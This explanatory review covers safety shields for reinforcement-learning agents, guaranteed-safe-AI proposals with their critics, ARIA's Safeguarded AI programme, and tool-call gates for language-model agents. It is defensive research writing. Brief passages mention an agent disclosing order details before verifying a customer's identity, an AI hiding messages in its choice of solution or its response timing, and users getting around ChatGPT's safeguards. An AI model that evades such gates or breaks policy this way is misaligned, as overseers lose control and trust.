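A shield with a limit on each step allows this because β is calculated as if the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on. For example, when a robot has to cross a dangerous bridge, the risk of each crossing is the same however many it has already made, so a shield that permits the first crossing also permits every later one.

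Scarbro and colleagues prove that the total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. This bound does not depend on how far ahead the shield looks when computing risks, so looking further ahead does not improve the general guarantee.

The length of a shield's look-ahead can still matter a great deal in a particular environment. In one test in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip at each step, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its trips ended in an unsafe state. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and no trips ended in an unsafe state.

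### A risk budget for the whole run

To limit the total, the shield has to keep track of how much risk the agent may still take. In the 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the state therefore includes a budget q, which starts at the highest acceptable probability of disaster. At each step the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget α(s′) to every state that might come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

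1. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
2. Each new budget α(s′) is at least β(s′), the least risk attainable from that state.

Since β is 1 in a disaster state, the budget there must be 1. The average budget never rises above its starting value, so the probability of ending up in a disaster state cannot exceed that value.

Suppose the delivery robot enters the yard with a risk budget of 5 per cent. It must reserve a budget of 20 per cent for the icy ramp, which accounts for 2 points of the average. That leaves 3 points for the clear path, where its budget is 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3 per cent. If it then takes a shortcut with a 3 per cent risk and survives, it has about 0.34 per cent left, so the shield blocks a second such shortcut. A limit of 5 per cent on each step would allow any number of these shortcuts.

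As well as forbidding actions, the shield can limit the probability with which the agent chooses them. If the robot has a risk budget of 5 per cent and must choose between an action with a risk of 8 per cent and one with no risk, it may take the risky action with a probability of up to 5/8.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under this shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit, provided β is exact. If β is slightly too high, the agent may lose some reward but stays within the limit, whereas the guarantee fails if β is too low. The usual method of computing β starts from zero in every state except the disasters and works upwards, so stopping it early gives values that are too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a method that also computes an upper bound, and build the shield from that bound.

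They tested the shield in six simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states even with the coins left out, which don't affect safety. The agents stayed within the limit throughout training in all six. Agents trained with two established methods that build the limit into the learning objective also learned to stay within it, but neither method earned a good reward in every environment.

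The shielded agents usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones. The delay was much longer when an agent had to get past a lake of lava with at most a 1 per cent chance of falling in. The unshielded agent immediately learned to head straight for the goal, while the shielded agent had to find a safer route across or around the lava.

### When the probabilities are estimates

The budget method requires designers to know every probability that affects safety. They usually have to estimate these from data, and a run without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The table gives the upper end of a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of an accident after a given number of accident-free attempts. The last column is for a model with 1,000 unknown probabilities that must all lie within their intervals simultaneously.

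| Attempts without an accident | One unknown probability | 1,000 unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 0.11% |

With a total risk limit of 1 per cent, 1,000 accident-free attempts would not be enough to permit the action even once in the larger model.

The robust shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in June 2026 use intervals of this kind. They work like the budget shield, except that the average budget must stay within the limit for the worst probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits respects the limit. Under mild assumptions, the shield also permits every policy that would respect the limit in the worst case.

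Data alone can't show that an outcome is impossible. The designers must either know which outcomes each action can have or supply a minimum probability for any outcome that can happen. If that minimum is 1 per cent, and the lower bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes seen so far add up to more than 99 per cent, any other outcome would fall below the minimum and so can't happen.

In the experiments, the researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With too few samples, they could not build a shield for a slippery version of Pac-Man, because in the worst case even the most careful agent would have exceeded the limit. With more samples, the rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the exact probabilities. Agents whose shields used single best estimates often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the limit when the number of samples was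 small or moderate.

The robust shields met the limit in these tests, but each evaluation covered only 15 episodes and the researchers repeated training only three times. That is too little data to measure how often rare disasters happen, so the proof is the main evidence that the shields are safe.

### Fitting a safe set to data

When states are continuous, an agent cannot sample every action in every state. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses data from some states to draw conclusions about others. The goal is a probabilistic version of the safe region, a set in which, from every state, some policy keeps the agent inside for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

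They assume that the designers can describe each state and action by a list of numerical features φ(x, u), and that the probability of any event at the next step is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown, but a computer can fit them by least squares. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for states and actions unlike those in the data. For a single step, the cautious estimate of the probability of staying inside the set is

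θ̂ · φ(x, u) − b · σ(x, u),

where θ̂ contains the fitted weights, σ measures how poorly the data cover that state and action, and b sets the degree of caution. The deletion algorithm then removes the states from which no policy reaches 1 − ε on this estimate.

However, this search tends to find sets that look safe because of errors in the data. The margin protects against errors for a set chosen in advance, but the search uses the data to choose this one. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect a second, independent batch of data and test the finished set on it once. If the set passes, it has the required property with the stated confidence.

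They tried the method on a modified version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. They used two learning algorithms, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) and SARSA (a close relative of Q-learning), and trained 30 agents with a shield and 30 without for each algorithm.

| Agents out of 30 | Q-network, no shield | Q-network, shield | SARSA, no shield | SARSA, shield |
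|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never left the safe set | 9 | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Reached the goal at least once | 23 | 28 | 23 | 20 |

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shielded SARSA agents reached the goal less often because the shield restricted the bold movements needed to build up speed. They adjusted the margin by hand instead of deriving it from the theorem's confidence level, so the results don't test the theorem. The method also needs an initial safe set, and its guarantee covers only N steps. If N is 1 and ε is 1 per cent, an agent could have a 63 per cent chance of leaving the set within 100 steps.

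### When the agent misreads its state

A shield with a perfect model can still permit a fatal action if it looks up the wrong state. Scarbro and colleagues consider an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from each image, sometimes incorrectly.

Their solution is *conformal prediction*, which turns the network's single estimate into a set of possible states. The standard procedure is:

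1. Collect images for which the true state is known and which the network has not seen in training.
2. For each image, record how little probability the network gave to the true state. This is the image's error score.
3. Choose a cut-off that covers the desired share of the scores. With 825 images and a target of 95 per cent, it is the 785th-lowest score.
4. For each new image, include every state whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

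The resulting set contains the true state with a probability of at least 95 per cent, provided that the new images come from the same source as the old ones. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the sets are then larger.

The shield then permits only the actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. If the aircraft might be in the centre or slightly to the left, it may still steer right. If it might be far to the left or far to the right, the shield blocks both turns, because each is unacceptable in one of those states. Going straight may also be too risky, which leaves the aircraft with no permitted action.

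Scarbro and colleagues tested the method with a small wheeled robot in a simulator, using five positions and three headings. Their shields permitted actions with a risk of up to 10, 20 or 30 per cent over the next five steps. As they raised the target for the sets from 95 to 99.5 per cent, the robot was less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but more likely to get stuck. It completed more runs at 95 per cent than a robot whose shield used only the network's single estimate, but fewer at the higher targets, because the other robot never got stuck.

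Scarbro and colleagues have not proved that a robot with imperfect perception stays safe. The bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ applies only to agents that always know their state, and conformal prediction gives no guarantee for a whole run. If errors were independent, sets that contain the true state 95 per cent of the time would miss it at least once in 30 steps with a probability of up to 79 per cent. The shield also changes where the robot goes, and therefore which images it sees, so the images used to choose the cut-off may no longer be representative. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield running and repeating the procedure, but leave this to future work.

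### What to do with a forbidden action

Once a shield has rejected an action, something else has to happen. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared three options in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022, later revised):

- *Masking* lets the agent choose only from the permitted actions, as the original preemptive shield does.
- *Replacement* substitutes a safe action for an unsafe choice, as a post-posed shield does.
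- *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice, as a barrier-function filter does.

They tested all three on balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All the provably safe variants stayed safe. Replacement performed best, although it is comparatively simple to build. Agents trained better when they received a penalty each time the safety check intervened. This early comparison covered only two small stabilisation tasks, so it does not show which option is best for a robot that has to plan a route.

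*Model predictive shielding*, which Bastani proposed in 2019, is a form of replacement. It checks each action by simulation and switches to a backup policy if the check fails, much like the black-box version of Simplex. The backup policy doesn't take the task into account, so a robot that has to pass an obstacle may repeatedly approach it and brake.

Banerjee and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. When the check fails, a planner searches for a short sequence of safe actions that earns as much reward as possible. It uses the agent's estimates of rewards beyond the end of the sequence, and the agent learns from the plans. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a limit on the reward lost in a recovery shrinks exponentially as the planned sequence gets longer. In their experiments, trained agents rarely needed the shield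 and earned more reward than agents trained with several competing methods.

### Learning about forbidden actions

Allowing for uncertainty makes these shields less permissive. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a robust shield blocks it. Even if the true risk is only 12 per cent, the shield keeps blocking the action, because the agent would have to try it to narrow that range.

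Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 experiments by sampling every action in every state in a simulator, where accidents do no harm. Hashimoto and colleagues partly avoid it, because experience with permitted actions can reveal something about forbidden ones with similar features. Brorholt and colleagues address the harder case, where the agent must collect its data in the real environment and can't choose where to start. They assume that the designers know which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely those outcomes are.

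Their agent learns its policy and its model together. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities from all the data so far and computes a new shield. The shield normally permits actions with a risk of up to 5 per cent over the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the safest action's. At first almost every action looks too risky, so this exception usually applies.

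Brorholt and colleagues found that new data alone did not solve the problem. Once the shield had found one acceptable route, an agent restricted to permitted actions eventually stopped trying others, and in two of the five test environments it missed better routes. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent explore by taking a random action 5 per cent of the time, even one the shield would block, so the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

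The drawback of caution is clearest in an environment where the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The table shows the average results of the final policies over 100 training runs.

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Built from learned intervals without a formal guarantee | 8.27 | about 4% |
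| Built from learned intervals with a formal guarantee | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The intervals with a guarantee are wider for the same amount of data. They kept the agent completely safe here, but its total reward was negative because every step carries a small penalty.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the agent in the gravity environment had no unsafe episodes, but its reward fell from 8.27 to −2.32. In another environment, where an ant has to get past a predator, the same change reduced the reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and roughly doubled the share of unsafe episodes, to 9.7 per cent.

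A cautious shield can even make an agent less safe. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. The shield had plenty of data about that route and little about the others, so it rated that route as comparatively safe and kept the agent on it, even where a safer one might have existed.

An optimistic shield instead assumes the lowest risk in each interval and blocks an action only once the data show that it is dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with one and gradually making it stricter. The agent would then explore most freely at the start of training, when the least is known about which actions are dangerous.

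## 2023 to 2026: Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The shields built so far protect agents with small, well-defined tasks, such as steering an aircraft along a taxiway. Since 2023 a group of researchers has proposed similar confinement for far more capable AI systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Because nobody could list the states such a system might encounter, the proposal requires the AI to prove that its planned actions are safe, and a simple program checks the proof.

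### Programs that carry proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that training an AI to share human preferences is not enough, because someone may misuse it or it may turn against people. They add that people could accept a proof even from an AI they don't trust, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's intentions and no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

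They build on *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to most of the world's important software and machines:

1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. AI systems turn these into ordinary software, with a proof that it meets a specification that people have written.
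3. Computer hardware refuses to run any software without a suitable proof.

They expect that the finished software will generally not consist of neural networks, which are too messy to verify. AI systems would have to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as conventional code.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders its DNA from a laboratory and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the group would have to get past all four checks.

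Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a powerful adversary may find that sequence. This is right in principle, because checking every state of a safe finite machine would prove it safe. But in practice, people know only that nobody has *found* a proof. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, so it may be safe without having a proof short enough to write down. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) adds that some safe programs have no proof of safety in the logical theory that the checker uses. The lack of a proof is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a system is unsafe.

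### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding a proof may require searching through an enormous number of strings, but a computer can check one just by going through it step by step. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of about 300 lines of code for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. It takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

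An 80-bit proof is one of about 10²⁴ candidates, but checking a candidate means reading only 80 bits. Dividing the problem makes the search smaller. If the theorem follows from two simpler statements with 40-bit proofs, there are only about two trillion candidates to search. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expected AI to make proofs much easier to find, as it had already learned to search the possible continuations of a game of chess or Go.

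People would then have to understand the checker but not the proof or the AI that found it. The checker and the definitions in the theorem must still be correct.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this programme into a general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers with better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

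A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components. The *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a *proof certificate*, which others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

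Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | human judges assess safety | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
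| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties | tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | models proved consistent with the laws of physics | logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | automated search for failures |
| 5 | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | parts written by AI and audited by people | the same search, using the AI's internal states |
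| 6 | | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people want, in every context | the same, starting where failures are most likely |
| 8 | | | a search that shows how much it has left to cover |
| 9 | | | a proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof that people can read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. A high level for one component cannot make up for a low level for another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the AI is safe in the simulator. A system can also use different levels for different parts of the world, such as an exact model of its own sensors and a much less precise model of the people nearby.

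Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whatever the person does. Control theorists treat disturbances in the same way, and both approaches can make a system too cautious to be useful. For example, a car that must allow for any pedestrian to jump in front of it at any moment can hardly drive in a town.

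### An action with its own proof

Dalrymple and colleagues describe formal verification as a gate between the AI and the world. A shield is a simple version of such a gate, in which the designers compute the safe region in advance. With proof certificates, the AI can supply the safe region instead.

Suppose the AI is in state x and proposes action u. As before, f(x, u, w) is the state that follows under disturbance w. Along with the action, the AI submits a set of states C and a backup rule π that picks an action in each of those states, and it proves that

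1. f(x, u, w) is in C for every disturbance w;
2. every state in C is acceptable under the specification;
3. for every state y in C, f(y, π(y), w) is also in C for every disturbance w.

The third statement makes C closed under the backup rule. If all three hold, the checker allows the action, because it leads to a state from which the backup can keep the system safe forever. If the AI's next proposal lacks a valid proof, the system follows the backup rule from the last certificate it accepted.

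Suppose the car is 46 metres from the cliff, travelling at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second per second. If the AI proposes to coast for a second, it can let π be full braking and let C be all the states with at least v²/16 metres of road left, which is the distance the car needs to stop from speed v. After coasting, the car will have 26 metres left and need 25 to stop, so the proof succeeds. No certificate can exist for accelerating, because that leads to a doomed state.

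A shield is the case where the designers supply the same C, the whole safe region, for every action. They can't do this when there are too many states to compute the region. An AI with certificates only has to find some closed region that contains the possible next states, by any method, including guesswork. The checker also blocks safe actions that the AI fails to prove safe, so how permissive the restriction is depends on how good the AI is at finding proofs.

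Two papers from 2026 develop this idea. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* recommends attaching a proof to each output because no fixed verifier can recognise every safe output. The verifier then doesn't have to search for a proof, but this doesn't help when an output's safety can't be proved in the verifier's logic. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes short certificates that a verifier can check without repeating the AI's computation or seeing all the private data behind it. Designers can build the agent however they like.

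Even with a valid certificate, people still have to take a lot on trust. *Containment Verification* (2026) makes this explicit for a policy that controls an agent's outside actions. The proof holds regardless of what the AI model does or how its developers trained it, but people have to trust the policy, the definitions that link it to the proof, and the proof-checking software. They also have to trust that every effect the agent has on the world passes through the interface described in the proof.

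### Boundaries as a specification

The second statement in the certificate refers to acceptable states, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that terms such as "harm" are hard to formalise.

David Dalrymple has taken an interest in specifying safety through *boundaries*, an idea that the researcher Andrew Critch developed in a series of essays in 2022. A cell has a membrane, a person has a skin, and an organisation has rules about who may enter its buildings or take its decisions. One can describe each of them by an inside I, a boundary B and an outside E. The boundary is intact if the outside affects the inside only through the boundary:

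P(next I | I, B, E) = P(next I | I, B).

Anyone who knows the present state of the inside and the boundary learns nothing more about what will happen inside by looking at the outside. A specification could forbid an AI from breaking this separation for any person or organisation. It would not need to list everything people value, and it would forbid many ways of killing someone that nobody had thought of.

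Dalrymple has presented this as a core safety property that would at least keep people alive, not as a full account of what is good for them. Even as a minimum, it needs additions. A surgeon cuts through the skin with the patient's consent, so the specification has to represent consent. A lie can ruin the person who believes it, even though it enters through the ears, which are a normal part of the boundary. Someone also has to decide whose boundaries count, for example whether those of the fish in a polluted river do.

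### Proofs about a model of the world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the most detailed criticism of the whole approach. Dickson's main objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, while people want guarantees about the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make the landing fail. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, and a short circuit could still have ruined it. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk. Nobody has proved that self-driving cars will not crash either, although such a proof would be very valuable.

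Nora Ammann, who wrote the 2024 framework with 16 others, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee concerns a model, but argues that the model has to be correct, not exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. If the model allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for things that couldn't, then whatever is safe in the model is safe in the world. In case the model is wrong, a monitor would compare its predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup controller when they differ.

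Her logic is sound, and control theorists have relied on it since 1971. It is less clear whether anything useful remains after allowing for so much. When the environment could push the cart on the short track, the cart's safe region was empty until it got a parking brake. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, doubts that anyone can build models of the open world that are both correct and informative. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the framework has merely moved the problem, because its advocates must now convince people that the world model matches the world. In a comment on Ammann's post, he adds that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless with a real guarantee.

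That last point goes too far, since a conditional guarantee gives people a reason to monitor whether its conditions hold. But such a monitor, like Fulton and Platzer's, detects an error only after it has occurred. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Small chances of modelling error therefore add up over a long run, as small risks per step do under a probabilistic shield.

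Shorter periods make the guarantee stronger, and Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough. In the black-box version of Simplex, each check covers only the next few steps and confirms that the backup can still take over. The system can run for years on such checks, as long as a safe backup is always available. For a power station, the backup may be a shutdown procedure, but it is less clear what it would be for an AI that negotiates contracts or runs a research laboratory.

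### Incomplete data and unknown biology

Even perfect physical laws can predict an outcome only from a known starting state, and Dickson argues that nobody can measure one in enough detail. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require more than a billion terabytes. If a proof about a drug or a chatbot depends on simulating people, the data for it will not exist for decades.

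Ammann answers that only exact predictions require complete data. Knowing the range in which a variable starts is often enough to show that it stays below a limit. A grid operator can prove that a line will not overload by assuming the highest plausible demand, without knowing how much each household will use. This works as long as small unknowns have small effects. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chaotic systems or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

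The two sides disagree most sharply about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro had described DNA synthesisers that would not operate without a proof of safety. The 2024 framework goes further and describes an AI that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

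Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation. A virus has to enter a cell to infect anyone, so one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The sequence passes if no pair of proteins can let the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback she accepts.

This is a good example of a cautious model, but it addresses a narrower question than the one in the framework. Dickson had pointed out that a sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell with gene-editing tools. It might also code for a poison or a crop virus. In a comment on the same post, Omohundro narrows the claim further, saying that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would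 show only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove that much, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

### Which machine, and what else it tells us

A customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser also has to know that the proof describes the machine they actually have. Dickson points out that the real circuits may contain a defect or a hidden back door, and that users of an online chatbot cannot inspect the computer it runs on. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a certificate to a particular system, and hardware that reveals tampering. She admits that people would then have to trust the hardware.

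Other critics worry that an AI could hide a message in a solution that meets the specification. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, the AI can convey 10 bits by choosing among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter notes that the AI could still send information through the time it takes to answer. The requirement also excludes most ordinary work, since there is no single correct way to design a bridge or write a report. As a weaker alternative, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice of solution can carry.

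Both sides expect AI to help with the proofs. Dickson doubts that it will help enough with models and specifications, which experts have worked on for decades, before it becomes dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find counterexamples, much as they already help programmers, while people make the final decisions. AI has improved faster at mathematics and programming than most people expected in 2024, but a computer can check answers in those fields in a way that it can't check whether a model of the world leaves out something important.

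### How much useful work has a small world model?

Both sides accept that formal verification works for software and that nobody can specify what makes a conversation safe. Dickson expects verified code to become important in power plants and water treatment. Ammann says guaranteed safe AI suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is not a promising way to build safe chatbots. She also limits it to AI that is not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics. An AI that did so could have effects that no existing world model includes.

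The two sides still disagree about how much valuable work lies between these extremes. Ammann believes there is more than one might think, and that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range. A commenter asked her what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify, and neither side has offered a figure. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful AI in general to argue that it is necessary. He calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

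Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the models must exist, because if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to predict the world well enough to stop it. But an attacker only needs to predict how one successful plan will unfold, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the gate might let through. The attacker's model can also be an unreadable neural network, while the framework calls for one that people can audit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among the subjects worth funding, but notes that formal world models are still hard to build.

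### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system has been a £59m programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. One group of teams would create a language for writing models and specifications, along with software for checking certificates. Another would train AI to write the models and produce verifiable controllers, and a third would test the results on problems such as balancing energy networks and running clinical trials.

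ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18m grant for the whole machine-learning area, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. He had told colleagues that he would probably select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once. The agency moved the money to the tools, which it now wanted to make useful for checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical machinery.

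ARIA later also dropped the next round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The applications were meant to show companies a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use systems might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that has to pass through it, while security software can protect a water company from an attacker's unconfined AI.

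Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027. She also writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so some of the teams are working on ways for people to write and audit them.

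None of this refutes the technical part of the original thesis. ARIA did not report that a gatekeeper had failed or that a world model had proved impossible to build, and its reason for cancelling the £18m grant was that AI was progressing too quickly. The political part is weaker now, because ARIA no longer expects timely agreement to release powerful AI only through such gates. The programme will also do less to answer the critics, because it has moved from energy grids and clinical trials, which would have tested whether a world model of a complicated physical system can be good enough to trust, to software, where Dickson already agreed that proofs work. ARIA's stated reasons for choosing software are urgency and faster feedback, not that physical systems were too hard to model.

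The early physical projects were allowed to finish. One of them, SAILS, illustrates the work that comes before any proof. To model the supply of medicines, its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses, according to ARIA. The team is now working with companies to build and test the systems.

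For the cybersecurity work, ARIA offered £2.5m to £3.5m to each team that builds verified software and £2m to £3m to a team that attacks it, as Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* reports. The builders must state which attacks their proofs cover. In the latest version of the call, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, they work in eight-week cycles, and the attackers test each verified system. A successful attack on software with a valid proof would show where the model or the specification was incomplete.

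## 2025 to 2026: Gates on the tool calls of language-model agents

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can model the open world well enough for a proof to be useful. An agent that acts only through a few software tools requires a much smaller model of its environment, and since 2025 several research groups have built shields for such agents.

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers let it act by giving it *tools*, which are functions such as "send an email" or "look up an order". The model writes a *tool call*, a message that names the tool and gives a value for each input, and ordinary software carries it out. A *gate* allows, blocks or rewrites the call before the software carries it out.

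Tool calls suit the older methods. They are separate events, like those in Ramadge and Wonham's factories, so controlling them doesn't require solving equations of motion. A program can also read the amount of a transfer without understanding prose. But a gate has to check the history as well as the call, because whether a call does harm often depends on what came before it. For example, deleting a record is fine if its owner asked for it, but not if the request came from a stranger's email.

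### Authenticate before reading records

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a gate that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. One example comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. A customer named Sofia Li gave an order number and asked to return a camera. The agent looked up the order and told her its details without confirming her identity, even though another language model, DynaGuard, was checking its calls against the policy.

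Agent-C needs the policy as a formal rule. Before the agent looks up the details of an order, it must have searched for the customer by email address, and the search must have found the person who owns that order. Slightly simplified, with o for the order, the rule is

for every time t: if the agent looks up o at t, then there is an earlier time t′ at which it searched for a customer and the result was the owner of o.

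The gate then works as follows:

1. The model writes a tool call.
2. Agent-C collects the facts that the rule mentions, such as who owns the order, using read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.
3. It adds the call to the history and passes the history and the rules to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Z3 has to determine whether the history has any continuation that satisfies the rules.
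4. If it has one, the software carries out the call. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another.

In Sofia Li's case, the history contained no search for the customer, and no later action can put one before the lookup. Adding the lookup would therefore make the history a bad prefix in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so Agent-C rejects the lookup and steers the model towards identifying the customer first.

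To replace a rejected call from a model that runs on the developer's own computers, Agent-C can rewind the text to the tool's name and make the rejected choice less likely. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the start. In tests with a small open model, rewinding used up to 40 per cent fewer input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and up to 54 per cent fewer output tokens than prompting again. If several attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's history.

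Step 3 checks only that *some* continuation satisfies the rules, but the agent may be unable to bring that continuation about. Suppose a hotel requires its agent to take a deposit after reserving a room, and allows a deposit only after a card check has returned "valid". Agent-C would let the agent reserve a room before checking the card, because the check might succeed. If the check fails, the agent cannot take the deposit and therefore cannot finish within the rules, so the reservation has led to a doomed state. The deletion algorithm would forbid the reservation until the card check has succeeded.

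### Results, and two other designs

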